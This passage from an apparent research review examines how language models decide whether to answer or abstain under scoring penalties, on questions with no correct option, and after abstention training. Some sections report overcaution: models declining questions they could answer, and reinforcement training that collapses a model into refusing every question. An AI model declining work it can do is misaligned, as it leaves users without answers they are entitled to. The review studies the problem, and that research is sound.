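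GPT-4o's near-zero score is little different from the zero a model would get by declining every question. At a penalty of four points, where the threshold is 80%, separate prompts improved its score only from −1.42 to −1.12. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o gave most of its answers a confidence between 80% and 89%, so it answered most questions under this penalty and declined most under the higher one. Only about 52% of its answers were right, so once separate prompts had fixed how it decided whether to answer, its inaccurate confidence estimates were the main problem.

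Separate prompts did slightly worse than the plain question when the penalty for errors was small, because the models still declined questions on which guessing would have been the better choice. Wu and colleagues advise leaving out the option to decline in such cases.

### Paying a model to abstain

An exam can also raise the threshold by rewarding abstention. If a right answer earns α points, an error costs β and abstaining earns γ, the threshold is

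t = (β + γ)/(α + β).

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) varied these payoffs on PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many about obscure people and works. They ran GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning. The table gives its coverage when a right answer earned one point, with the implied threshold in brackets.

| Reward for abstaining | Coverage, errors cost nothing | Coverage, errors cost one point |
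|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% (0%) | 84.8% (50%) |
| 0.2 | 76.7% (20%) | 68.8% (60%) |
| 0.4 | 76.4% (40%) | 68.9% (70%) |
| 0.6 | 73.5% (60%) | 68.2% (80%) |
| 0.8 | 73.7% (80%) | 64.8% (90%) |

With the error penalty in place, adding a reward of 0.2 for abstaining raised the threshold by 10 percentage points and reduced GPT-5 mini's coverage by 16 points. Increasing the reward to 0.8 raised the threshold by another 30 points but reduced coverage by only 4 more. The model's stated confidence varied widely, so the higher threshold could have removed many more answers. It seems to have responded to the presence of a reward but not to its size. At the 90% threshold, 60% of its answers were right, so it averaged 0.2 points per answer, when abstaining would have earned 0.8.

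Payoffs that implied the same threshold could also produce different coverage. At a threshold of 60%, coverage was 73.5% without a penalty and 68.8% with one. GPT-5 mini declined 12% of questions even when a wrong answer scored no worse than declining, perhaps because every version of the prompt included an instruction to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know.

Extreme rewards and penalties had mixed effects. With an abstention reward of 0.4 points, raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 points should have stopped almost all answers, but the share of potential errors that GPT-5 mini withheld went from 48% to 47%. When the abstention reward was raised to 40 points, even a right answer scored 39 points less than abstaining. The model then withheld 78% of its potential errors, but still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right. The wide error margin on this run suggests a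 small sample.

Zong and colleagues also added five general principles to the prompt, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. With a reward of 0.4 and a penalty of one point, this lowered coverage from 69% to 56%, a bigger drop than GPT-5 mini's when the threshold rose from 60% to 90%. The share of its answers that were wrong fell from 42% to 36%.

The full method, I-CALM, combines these principles with the payoffs and a request for a confidence rating. Zong and colleagues judged it by the share of errors withheld minus the share of right answers withheld, the same calculation as Cacioli's withdraw delta. They compared I-CALM with a cut-off on stated confidence that kept the same number of answers.

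| Model | I-CALM | Cut-off on stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.28 |

Zong and colleagues report an average improvement of 28.7%, but most of that comes from Llama. For GPT-5 mini, the cut-off was better. Each model gave its withheld answer as a best guess in the same reply, right after "I don't know", which could have encouraged careless guessing. But GPT-5 mini's overall accuracy was about the same as when it just answered the questions, so this format probably had little effect.

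### One line against the threshold

Small open models are even more sensitive to wording. Moon tested 12 checkpoints, or versions of a model saved at different stages of training, from four families with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The questions came from PopQA and TriviaQA, and the prompt stated the threshold in the wording of Kalai and colleagues. In half of the runs, Moon added the line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain".

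Without the line, average abstention fell from 24% to 19% as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, although the rule requires abstention to rise with the threshold. With the line, it fell by only 0.8 percentage points, from 93% to 92%. Even with no scoring rule, adding the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

The models also failed the second check. Without the line, they declined an average of 13.5% of questions at one threshold but answered them at a higher one. For the final version of OLMo 3, the figure was 40%. With the line, the average was 2%, mostly because the models declined nearly everything.

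Moon also tried other wordings at a threshold of 0.75.

| Prompt | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| Rule, plus a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| Told to answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise "abstain" | 10% |
| Rule in the wording of Kalai and colleagues | 20% |
| Rule stated as a three-point penalty | 24% |
| Told to reply "I don't know" if less than 75% sure | 35% |
| Told to say "I don't know" if it doesn't know, with no threshold | 55% |
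| Rule, plus the "I abstain" line | 91% |

Two prompts that differ mainly in whether they supply the words "I don't know" gave abstention rates of 10% and 35%. The prompt with no threshold produced more abstention than any prompt that only stated the threshold. An instruction to reply briefly lowered abstention, so brevity can't explain the effect of the "I abstain" line. That effect could come from naming the reply, ruling out every other kind of hedge, or both.

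A plain invitation to say "I don't know" doesn't have a predictable effect either. When Zong and colleagues used one on PopQA, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 3 8B 0.2%. A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model has taken the consequences of an error into account.

Declining nearly every question isn't necessarily irrational for a weak model. With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 0.5, the final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions, and when forced to answer, it got only 32% of those right. A model that estimated its chance of being right at below 50% on all of them would have been correct on average. But it would also have withheld correct answers that it could have identified by using its own signals better, as Moon went on to show.

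### Telling the model its chances

If a model ignores the threshold because it cannot estimate how likely it is to be right, supplying the probability should help. Moon showed each model one of its own answers, stated a probability c (from 20% to 95%) that the answer was correct, repeated the scoring rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain.

Between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the right decision changes for answers at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85%. It stays the same for answers at 20%, 40% and 95%. Moon's measure compares the two groups. If G(c, t) is the model's probability of giving the answer,

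response = mean over {60, 70, 80, 85} of [G(c, 0.5) − G(c, 0.9)] − mean over {20, 40, 95} of [G(c, 0.5) − G(c, 0.9)].

A model that follows the rule strictly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

A model that responds gradually scores well below 1 even if its cut-offs are correct, so Moon also estimated the cut-offs. The final version of OLMo 3 became more likely to answer than abstain at a stated probability of 55% when the threshold was 50%, and at 68% when the threshold was 90%. Tulu 3's cut-off fell as the threshold rose.

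Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave about as much weight to their own P(True) for the answer as to the probability they were given. When Moon removed the question and answer and referred only to an unnamed quiz question, the average response rose to 0.18, and to between 0.30 and 0.51 for the Tulu 3 checkpoints. The models handled the bet better without a real question, as did the larger models in Wu and colleagues' gamble.

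### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can avoid the problem by taking the decision away from the model. Moon had the models answer every question, measured P(True) for each answer, and converted it into a probability of being correct using the success rates observed at each level of P(True). A rule then kept only the answers whose probability was above the threshold, so coverage couldn't rise with the threshold. The table compares this rule with the "I abstain" line on the same 500 questions. The last three columns give the average points gained over declining everything, when a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns t.

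| Threshold | Line: coverage (accuracy) | Outside rule: coverage (accuracy) | Gain, line | Gain, outside rule | Gain, perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% (82%) | 46% (71%) | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% (84%) | 17% (82%) | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% (81%) | 4% (89%) | −0.005 | 0.001 | 0.047 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the outside rule was clearly better, because it answered far more questions while keeping its accuracy well above 50%. When Moon made both methods answer the same number of questions, neither was clearly better at choosing which ones to answer. At 0.75 and 0.9, the rule gained almost nothing, although perfect selection would have gained something. P(True) didn't identify enough answers that were nearly certain to be right.

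The rule's performance also depends on where its success rates come from. In the table, they come from the same 500 questions, with each answer's own result left out of the calculation. Moon then calculated them on TriviaQA and used them on PopQA. At a threshold of 0.75, the rule answered 29% of the questions, but only about half of those answers were right, so it scored worse than both declining everything and the "I abstain" line. A P(True) high enough to justify answering ordinary trivia was not high enough for obscure facts. When Moon calculated the rates on PopQA and used them on TriviaQA, the rule was too cautious but still beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5.

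Anyone who uses this method needs graded questions like the ones their users will ask, but the number can be modest. For OLMo 3 at a threshold of 0.75, the rule lost points when Moon set it with 100 graded answers and gained points with 200.

### Training on stated thresholds

Moon also tried to train OLMo 3 7B to follow thresholds by itself, using 2,276 TriviaQA questions. The training examples rewarded an answer when the converted P(True) was above the stated threshold and "I don't know" otherwise. The first version's prompts used two thresholds, 0.5 and 0.9, and the second version's used four. The table gives coverage on new questions, and an asterisk marks thresholds that appeared in training.

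| Threshold | Trained on two | Trained on four | Outside rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64%* | 68% |
| 0.5 | 31%* | 27%* | 36% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 19% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0%* | 0%* | 1% |

The first version answered more questions at 0.5 than at 0.3, so it had not learned what the threshold meant. The second passed both checks almost perfectly, with reversals on only 0.1% of questions, and scored better than declining everything at 0.4 and 0.6, two thresholds it had not seen. It failed a stricter test that Moon had set in advance, which required its decisions at each new threshold to match the outside rule for that threshold better than the rules for neighbouring ones. Moon trained the second version only once and on 50% more examples, so the extra thresholds may not explain all of the improvement.

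Both versions had learned to react to a particular sentence in the prompt, and neither stayed cautious when the prompt changed slightly. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised coverage at 0.75 to about 93%. When Moon stated the rule as a penalty of 1, 3 or 4 points, the first version answered between 32% and 42% of questions, and it did not answer fewer as the penalty rose.

Moon also trained OLMo 3 to give better confidence estimates, leaving an outside rule to decide whether to answer. In two of the three runs, the model ended up stating 29% confidence for almost every answer, which is as useless for deciding which questions to decline as model B's constant 60%.

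The results were better on another model, Qwen2.5-7B. Training on two thresholds raised its score from −0.05 to 0.09 points per question at an unseen threshold of 0.75, where a wrong answer loses three points. Confidence training also worked, producing a range of ratings that an outside rule could use. Each result comes from a single run on 500 questions, but they show that the failures on OLMo 3 don't rule out the approach.

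### Why some models did respond

In other experiments, models did decline more as the stated threshold rose. Moon notes this result for the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested, and Kumaran and colleagues found it in models they instructed to answer only above a given confidence.

Some evidence supports the obvious explanation, model size. In three families, Moon found that a larger model reacted more strongly to being told its probability of being right. For example, the score rose from 0.15 in Qwen3-8B to 0.46 in Qwen3-14B. But with the "I abstain" line, Qwen3-14B's abstention on real questions rose by only 3.4 points between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. Abstention rose by no more than 4.8 points in any of the eight additional models Moon tested, which had up to 32 billion parameters. As models grow, they may get better at using a probability they are given before they get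 better at using their own estimates.

Extended reasoning doesn't seem to be enough to make models decline more when errors are penalized more. Two reasoning models in RiskEval behaved like the rest, and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 still needed separate prompts. Moon's test of a reasoning version of OLMo 3 used only 100 questions, too few to tell a small effect from none.

The way a prompt states the stakes could also matter. Kalai et al. and Kumaran et al. stated the threshold as a probability, while Wang et al. and Zong et al. stated points, which the model has to convert into a threshold. The conversion is easy in isolation, but Wu et al. found that models seldom do it in the middle of another task. Supplying the threshold can't be enough, though, because Moon's small models had it and still declined less when errors were penalized more.

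The type of question affects how much room models have to decline more often as the penalty for errors rises. On Humanity's Last Exam, six of the ten models in RiskEval stated an average confidence of about 85% or more, so most penalties below five gave them little reason to change. GPT-5 mini's results on PopQA show that higher penalties don't always make models decline more on factual questions either.

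People themselves may not respond very strongly to a harsher penalty. Koriat and Goldsmith's students answered only slightly fewer questions under the harsh penalty than under the mild one. But they chose well which questions to answer under both, so a small change in coverage was enough to bring them close to the higher threshold.

The remedy depends on which step fails. Small open models often need an explicit option to decline in the prompt, and even then they don't apply the threshold. GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini can do much better when the decision to answer or decline is moved from the original prompt to a second prompt or a line of code. At thresholds near 90%, overconfident errors still remain, and only better confidence estimates can remove them.

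No one has yet tested the same frontier models with both kinds of prompt on the same questions. Doing so would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the wording. The models in these experiments are well behind today's best. A useful test of a current model would state the rule as a threshold and as a penalty, with and without a named way to decline, and report which questions the model answers in each case.

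## Exam questions that have no correct answer

The penalty experiments used questions that had a right answer. Other researchers write questions to which every direct answer is wrong, using four main methods.

| Method | Example | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the right option | Capital of Australia: Sydney, Melbourne or Perth? | It isn't listed |
| Replace the right option with an opt-out | Capital of Australia: Sydney, Melbourne, Perth or none of the above? | None of the above |
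| Leave out a needed fact | My dog needs 5 mg of a drug per kilogram. How much should I give her? | It depends on her weight |
| Invent the subject | What is entermolecule chemistry? | There seems to be no such field |

As with the Rosenblatt Award question, only a model that knows Australia's capital is Canberra can tell that the correct answer is missing from the answer choices. A model that doesn't know the capital can decline only because it is unsure.

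A model can therefore decline the questions it can't answer but still fail on questions with no correct option, for example by choosing Sydney as Australia's capital when Canberra isn't listed. The reverse is also possible, since a model that rejects every list missing the answer it has worked out may still guess when it can't work one out. Questions about invented subjects come closer to testing self-knowledge, because a model can rarely prove that a term doesn't exist and has to detect that it has no information about it.

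A model that declines everything passes all four tests, so researchers have to mix in ordinary questions.

### Medical exams with the answer removed

MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 questions, is an early medical example. In *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) reported that models had trouble recognising the limits of their knowledge, adjusting their confidence and spotting questions that lacked the information needed to answer them. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reran the questions on GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.5 and countered that these are separate abilities. A model could be good at noticing a missing answer but bad at rating its confidence, so saying that models "lack metacognition" may be too broad.

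In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five models on 500 questions from MedQA, which is based on US licensing exams, and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on African medical schools. They deleted the right option from half of each set and mixed the two halves together. The MedQA results for missing answers therefore come from 250 questions, though readers of the abstract could think all 500 had lost their answer.

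The models returned a letter or a blank, with a confidence rating and a short rationale. The baseline prompt allowed them to abstain if no option was appropriate. A second, "safety" prompt also required them to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct. The table gives the share of altered questions on which each model still chose an option.

| Model | MedQA, baseline | MedQA, safety prompt | AfriMed-QA, baseline | AfriMed-QA, safety prompt |
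|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 53% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 68% | 47% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 73% | 34% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 74% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 82% | 66% |

With 250 questions, each MedQA figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The models did well on the intact questions, so they probably knew most of the deleted answers, and ignorance can't explain most of these choices. But Handler and colleagues didn't also ask the original versions of the altered questions, so they can't tell which answers each model knew.

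The ranking doesn't reflect general caution either. Claude Opus 4.7 was the worst of the five models at rejecting options that include no correct answer, yet it gave inappropriate guidance on 59% of 191 requests that physicians had written to draw out unsafe advice, compared with 74% to 91% for the others.

*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the correct option with an opt-out and tested several wordings of it on 17 models. On difficult clinical cases with three wrong options, GPT-5.2 chose the opt-out about half the time when it was worded "None of the above", but only 25% of the time when it was worded "I don't know" and 20% when it was worded "I need assistance". Random guessing would pick the opt-out 25% of the time.

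Guo and colleagues take this as reluctance to admit uncertainty, but part of it has a simpler explanation. If GPT-5.2 knows the diagnosis and can't find it on the list, the correct answer is "None of the above" rather than "I don't know". The same problem affects *When Confidence Fails* (2026), which replaces the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The case still contains the same information, so a model that can solve it has a reason to avoid that reply.

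Guo and colleagues also report that larger models have a larger "humility deficit", which is accuracy when the right answer is listed minus the opt-out rate when it isn't. The deficit can grow even when a model improves on both measures. A small model with 30% accuracy and a 10% opt-out rate has a deficit of 20 points. A large one with 85% accuracy and a 50% opt-out rate has a deficit of 35 points, even though it opts out five times as often when the right answer is missing.

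### Leaving out a fact

*AbstentionBench* contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lack a needed fact, while others rest on a false premise, ask about something nobody knows, depend on personal opinion, are unclear, or concern events after the model's training. The researchers made mathematics and science problems with missing facts by deleting everything before the final question. Their main measure is the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines.

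The models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, declined nearly all the questions in one set of known unknowns but almost none in a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger versions of Llama did hardly better than small ones.

The most surprising result is that training models to reason at length before answering reduced abstention by 24% on average. The researchers compared s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B, the model it was built from, and compared the original Llama 3.3 70B with a version trained to imitate DeepSeek R1. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science, where s1.1 had become more accurate on the answerable questions. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 tokens to as many as 4,096 improved its accuracy further but left abstention flat or lowered it.

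The models often expressed doubt about the missing fact in their written reasoning, but then made one up and gave a definite answer. In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, this looks like a failure of control rather than monitoring, although the written reasoning may not reflect how the models reached their answers. Two pairs of models also provide only limited evidence about reasoning in general. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort.

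Reasoning seems to help models when the correct option is missing. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* reports that Bedi and colleagues replaced the right option in medical questions with "None of the other answers". Accuracy fell by 27 to 38 percentage points for four ordinary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, but by 16 for the reasoning model o3-mini and 9 for another, DeepSeek R1. Guo and colleagues also found that asking models to reason step by step raised their opt-out rate by 2 to 9 points, depending on the dataset.

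The contrast probably arises because a model that solves a problem in full can check its answer against the list and find that it isn't there. When the question omits a necessary fact, the model can finish the solution only by assuming one. No one has tested this explanation by giving the same models both kinds of question.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, expanded their earlier study of medical questions with and without an opt-out. They took questions from MedQA and from AMBOSS, a private set of clinical questions, and used GPT-4.1-mini to remove the most important clue from each.

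Abstention rates depended more on the model than on whether the clue was removed. On AMBOSS, without examples or step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B declined 37% of the intact questions and 45% of those with a clue missing. For Microsoft's phi-4, the figures were 1% and 4%. The published rate for all four GPT models is zero in every AMBOSS condition. That may be a recording error, since one pair of GPT-4o's step-by-step results, with and without the clue, is identical to four decimal places.

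Many of the altered questions could still be answered. GPT-4.1 chose the original correct option on 74% of intact AMBOSS questions and on 60% of those with a clue missing, so it would have lost many correct answers by declining every question with a missing clue. Human reviewers judged that a clinician would hold back from answering 38 of 49 altered questions. The Qwen models they reviewed abstained on 5 of those 38 and on 2 of the other 11.

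Machcha and colleagues are right that the models often fail to abstain when they should, but their conclusion that the models rarely abstain unnecessarily is doubtful. Abstention was appropriate in 71% of the cases where the models abstained and in 78% of all the altered questions, so abstaining at random would have done about as well. However, the models abstained only seven times, which is too few to settle the matter.

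It is harder to score how a model handles missing facts in ordinary conversation than on a multiple-choice exam, where choosing a wrong drug is a much clearer error. Handler and colleagues used 181 health questions that physicians had tagged as low-risk but lacking context, and the five models answered 73% to 96% of them without asking for more information. When one patient described recurrent hand tremors, Grok 3 listed possible causes, gave interim advice and recommended a follow-up visit. This counted as a failure, but many patients would find such a reply useful.

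GPT-5.4, one of the models under test, also judged the answers for the main scores in that part of the study. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that using a judge from the same provider as the model can change how safe the model appears.

### Inventing the subject

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented more than 62,000 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". They discarded any phrase that appeared in a text collection of more than two trillion tokens, then asked models about the rest. Any reply that gave information about the invented thing counted as a hallucination.

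Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered the full set. Gemma 3 12B had a hallucination rate of 73%, compared with 9% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 7% for Llama 3.1 8B. These rates should be compared with how often each model declined real terms, because the models that declined more invented terms also tended to decline more real ones. Llama's low rate may therefore partly reflect a general reluctance to answer.

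The rule that counts any information as a hallucination also seems too strict for some items. One invented event is the "Battle for Wagner", but Union troops fought two battles for Fort Wagner in South Carolina in 1863. A model that described them would probably have understood the question. An invented disease, "levamisole dermatitis", combines the name of a real drug with a word for skin inflammation, so a model could sensibly explain what the phrase would mean. A thing can exist even if the exact phrase for it doesn't appear in a large collection of text.

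Comparing different questions about the same invented things is more informative, because faulty items affect both kinds of question. The average hallucination rate was 16% when Jung and Gonen asked whether something existed and 33% when they asked what it meant. Models often denied that a term existed when asked directly, but defined it when the question assumed it existed.

### Obedience or error?

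An exam question also implies that one of the options is right. A model that picks the nearest option may be following instructions, like a student who suspects a misprint and marks the closest answer. Its choice would then reveal little about whether it had noticed that no option was correct.

Some of the prompts are open to this objection. Machcha and colleagues told their models that only one option was correct and asked them to do their best to select it. For the open-ended health questions, Handler and colleagues used a baseline prompt that asked for a "clear, direct" response, then counted many direct responses as failures.

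DeepSeek R1's results also suggest that obedience to exam instructions matters. When the right option was deleted and the model could decline only by returning a blank, it chose a wrong option on 78% of the altered MedQA questions. When Bedi and colleagues included "None of the other answers" as an option, it chose the right option almost as often as it had on the original questions. That option is correct, so a model can follow the usual exam instructions and still reject the rest. The two studies used different questions and prompts, but those differences would have to be large to explain such a wide gap.

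Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, offer the best test of the objection because they varied the instruction and checked what each model knew. They took 1,118 mathematics problems with ten options each and deleted the correct option from each. For each model, they looked at the problems it had solved in every run when the correct answer was listed. A right answer would have earned four points, a wrong one lost one point, and abstaining scored zero.

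The study compared three prompts. One stated only the scoring, another also dealt with uncertainty, and the last told the model to abstain if no listed option was valid. The table gives the share of reliably solved problems on which each model chose a wrong option.

| Model | Scoring only | Abstain if uncertain | Abstain if no option is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31% | 33% | 9% |
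| GPT-5-mini | 24% | 22% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22% | 23% | 14% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23% | 21% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41% | 48% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 76% | 65% | 46% |

The instruction about uncertainty made almost no difference on average. We should expect this if rejecting all the listed options and recognising one's own ignorance are separate skills, since a model that has solved the problem has little reason to be uncertain. Mentioning that there might be no valid option reduced every model's errors by at least about a third, so a good part of the failure comes from assuming that one of the options is correct.

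Obedience can't explain the remaining errors, because the models had solved these problems repeatedly and the prompt told them what to do if the answer was missing. Stronger models made such errors too. GPT-5 chose a wrong option on 10% of the problems it had reliably solved, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 19%. On a smaller set of questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini's rate was 42%.

The scoring may explain some of this. A right answer earns four points and a wrong one loses one, so choosing an option raises the expected score whenever it has more than a 20% chance of being right. A model that calculates 41 and finds 42 on the list might choose 42 in case its arithmetic was wrong. Kim and Jung also tried penalties of half a point and two points and found little change, but these only move the threshold to 11% and 33%. A penalty of 20 or 40 points would be a better test of whether the scoring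 led the models to guess.

Other studies also found that the instruction matters. Handler and colleagues' safety prompt cut the average rate at which models chose an option on the altered MedQA questions from 71% to 47%. For four of the five models, accuracy on intact questions fell by only about one percentage point, so these models became better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Grok 3 improved most on the altered questions but lost more accuracy on the intact ones, which suggests that it partly became more reluctant to answer any question.

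*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* explicitly invited models to abstain on 100 MedQA questions. When the right option or the clinical context was removed, the best models still chose a wrong option about one time in ten, and the worst about one time in five. These rates are far below those Handler and colleagues found, but the two studies used different models as well as different prompts. In *AbstentionBench*, a system prompt that described when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models without causing many needless abstentions.

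Worked examples can have the same effect as an instruction. When Machcha and colleagues showed models four solved questions first, Qwen3-8B's abstention rate on AMBOSS questions with a missing clue rose from 11% to 29%, while its rate on intact questions stayed at 6% to 8%. However, "Abstain" was the right answer to about a quarter of the examples used with the altered questions and to none of those used with the intact ones. The model may have learned from the examples that abstaining was sometimes right, rather than how to spot missing clues.

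How much obedience matters depends on the purpose of the test. Researchers who want to know whether a model can detect a missing answer should tell it that answers may be missing, because otherwise they can't tell whether it failed to notice the problem or noticed and chose to answer anyway. But results without the warning better predict how a model will respond to someone who forgets to mention a dog's weight, since that person gives no warning either. This holds even if the model could have spotted the problem when told to look for it.

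## Training models to decline what they do not know

A prompt that asks for caution helps only if someone remembers to include it and words it well. Training might make a model decline without such a prompt. Developers have tried fine-tuning the model on examples of declining, rewarding it for abstaining instead of making errors, rewarding it for stating its confidence accurately, and training a separate selector to decide which of its answers to show.

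Any of these methods can look successful simply because the model answers fewer questions, so a fair test compares selective accuracy at equal coverage. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison by setting a confidence cut-off on the model not trained to decline, so that it answers the same share of questions as the trained one.

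### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

Zhang, Diao and Lin (2023) introduced an early method in *R-Tuning*. They argued that ordinary fine-tuning encourages invention because it makes a model complete every answer, whether or not it knows the facts. According to *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), developers using R-Tuning first find the training questions that the model gets wrong, then fine-tune it to respond to those with a refusal such as "I don't know" and to answer the others. Zhang, Diao and Lin reported that refusal carried over to other tasks, and called it a "meta-skill".

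The labels are accurate only for the model that produced them, because later training can add or remove knowledge. The method also did worse than a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict whether its answer is correct. Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied the method to three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on three sets of factual questions. On average, 71% of the trained models' answers were right. When the original models answered the same share of questions, selected by a cut-off on the probe's predictions, 75% of their answers were right.

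*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* reran R-Tuning on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Average precision, the measure R-Tuning's inventors used, rose from 15% to 93%, but the share of trivia questions the model answered correctly fell from 43% to 21%.

### Paying for abstention

In reinforcement learning, a model tries each question several times, and training makes the replies with higher rewards more likely. If a right answer earns +1 and anything else earns −1, an abstention scores the same as an error. *TruthRL* (2025) gives abstentions 0 instead. Its algorithm, GRPO, compares replies to the same question. When a group contains only errors and abstentions, the abstentions become more likely. When it also contains a right answer, that answer scores higher than the abstentions, so the model learns to answer. This method doesn't require anyone to label in advance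 which questions the model knows.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, let the penalty vary:

reward = +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", −λ for a wrong answer.

This is the familiar error-penalty rule with λ in place of L, so answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average.

| Penalty λ | Threshold | Average reward at p = 0.4 | Average reward at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
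| 0 | 0% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 67% | −0.80 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 83% | −2.60 | −0.20 |
| 10 | 91% | −5.60 | −1.20 |

With a penalty of 1 or 2, the model should decline the question it has a 40% chance of getting right and answer the other. With a penalty of 5 or more, it should decline both.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B for each size of penalty for wrong answers, using 80,000 puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The copy trained without a penalty solved about 85% of the test puzzles and got most of the rest wrong. The copy trained with a penalty of 1 solved 77.5%, declined 19.5% and got at most 3% wrong. Per 100 puzzles, it gave 7 or 8 fewer right answers than the first copy and about 12 fewer wrong ones. Declining the same number of puzzles at random would have lost about 17 right answers, so the model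 tended to decline puzzles it was more likely to get wrong. Mohamadi and colleagues didn't test it on other kinds of question, or compare it with a model that answers the same share of puzzles but declines those where its confidence is below a cut-off.

The model was also more cautious than its reward justified. When the researchers repeated the puzzles it had declined, asking each up to 64 times in all, it solved 92.5% of the full set and declined only 0.5%. About 15 of the 19 additional answers per 100 puzzles were right, well above the 50% chance of being right at which answering starts to raise the expected reward. The model seems to have declined many puzzles because one line of reasoning failed, not because they were beyond its ability.

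Higher penalties made training less stable. With a penalty of 10, abstention jumped to about 90% early in training and then settled at around 40%. With a penalty of 20, the model eventually declined every question.

### Why models learn to decline everything

This collapse is common, and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how it happens. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions right on average, and scores 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. It averages −0.2 per question if it answers everything and zero if it declines everything. The quickest way to raise its average reward is to answer every kind of question less often, including those it would get right 80% of the time. The reward then rises towards zero, so the training chart shows improvement even as the model stops answering.

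The model then has trouble recovering because it learns only from the replies it tries. If it answers with probability a = σ(v), where training adjusts v, the push on v from the reward is

a(1 − a) × [p − λ(1 − p)].

The term in brackets is the average reward for answering. The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. At 1%, even a question well worth answering has hardly any effect.

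Developers usually add a KL penalty for drifting away from the original model, which should pull the model back. Che and colleagues prove that this pull contains the same factor a(1 − a), so it weakens as a approaches 0 or 1, when it is needed.

GRPO adds another problem, because it divides rewards by their spread within each group. If one reply in a group of eight is an answer and the other seven are abstentions, the answer's scaled reward is √7 when right and −√7 when wrong, whatever the penalty. A developer might set a penalty of 4.5 so that the model answers only when it is more than 82% likely to be right, but groups like this one would train it to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

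Within ten training steps, this reward suppressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to questions it could still solve. In the only run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the model eventually recovered, as the theory allows. The proof applies when answering everything loses points on average and the model's decisions on different questions are linked. A penalty low enough that guessing gains points on average therefore avoids the trap.

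### An objective that resists collapse

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, saw the same collapse when they gave 1 for a right answer, c for abstaining and 0 for an error. With c = 0.4, a standard algorithm taught Qwen3-1.7B to abstain on every training problem. They then replaced the average reward with

(1 − c) log P(right) + c log(1 − P(wrong)).

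The first logarithm falls without limit as P(right) approaches zero, so a model that almost always abstains still gets a strong push towards answering.

The new objective also permits more guessing. If a model is right with probability p whenever it tries a question, it maximises the objective by always trying when p is at least c, and by trying with probability (1 − c)/(1 − p) when p is lower. With c = 0.5 and p = 0.4, it should try 83% of the time, whereas under the original reward it should always abstain.

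Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Each prompt ended with one of five sentences, ranging from a request to be "very optimistic" (c = 0) to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing" (c = 0.8). On AIME, an American mathematics competition, the error rate was 79.1% with the optimistic wording and 8.9% with the careful wording. The careful wording also lowered the share of right answers by 3.1 percentage points.

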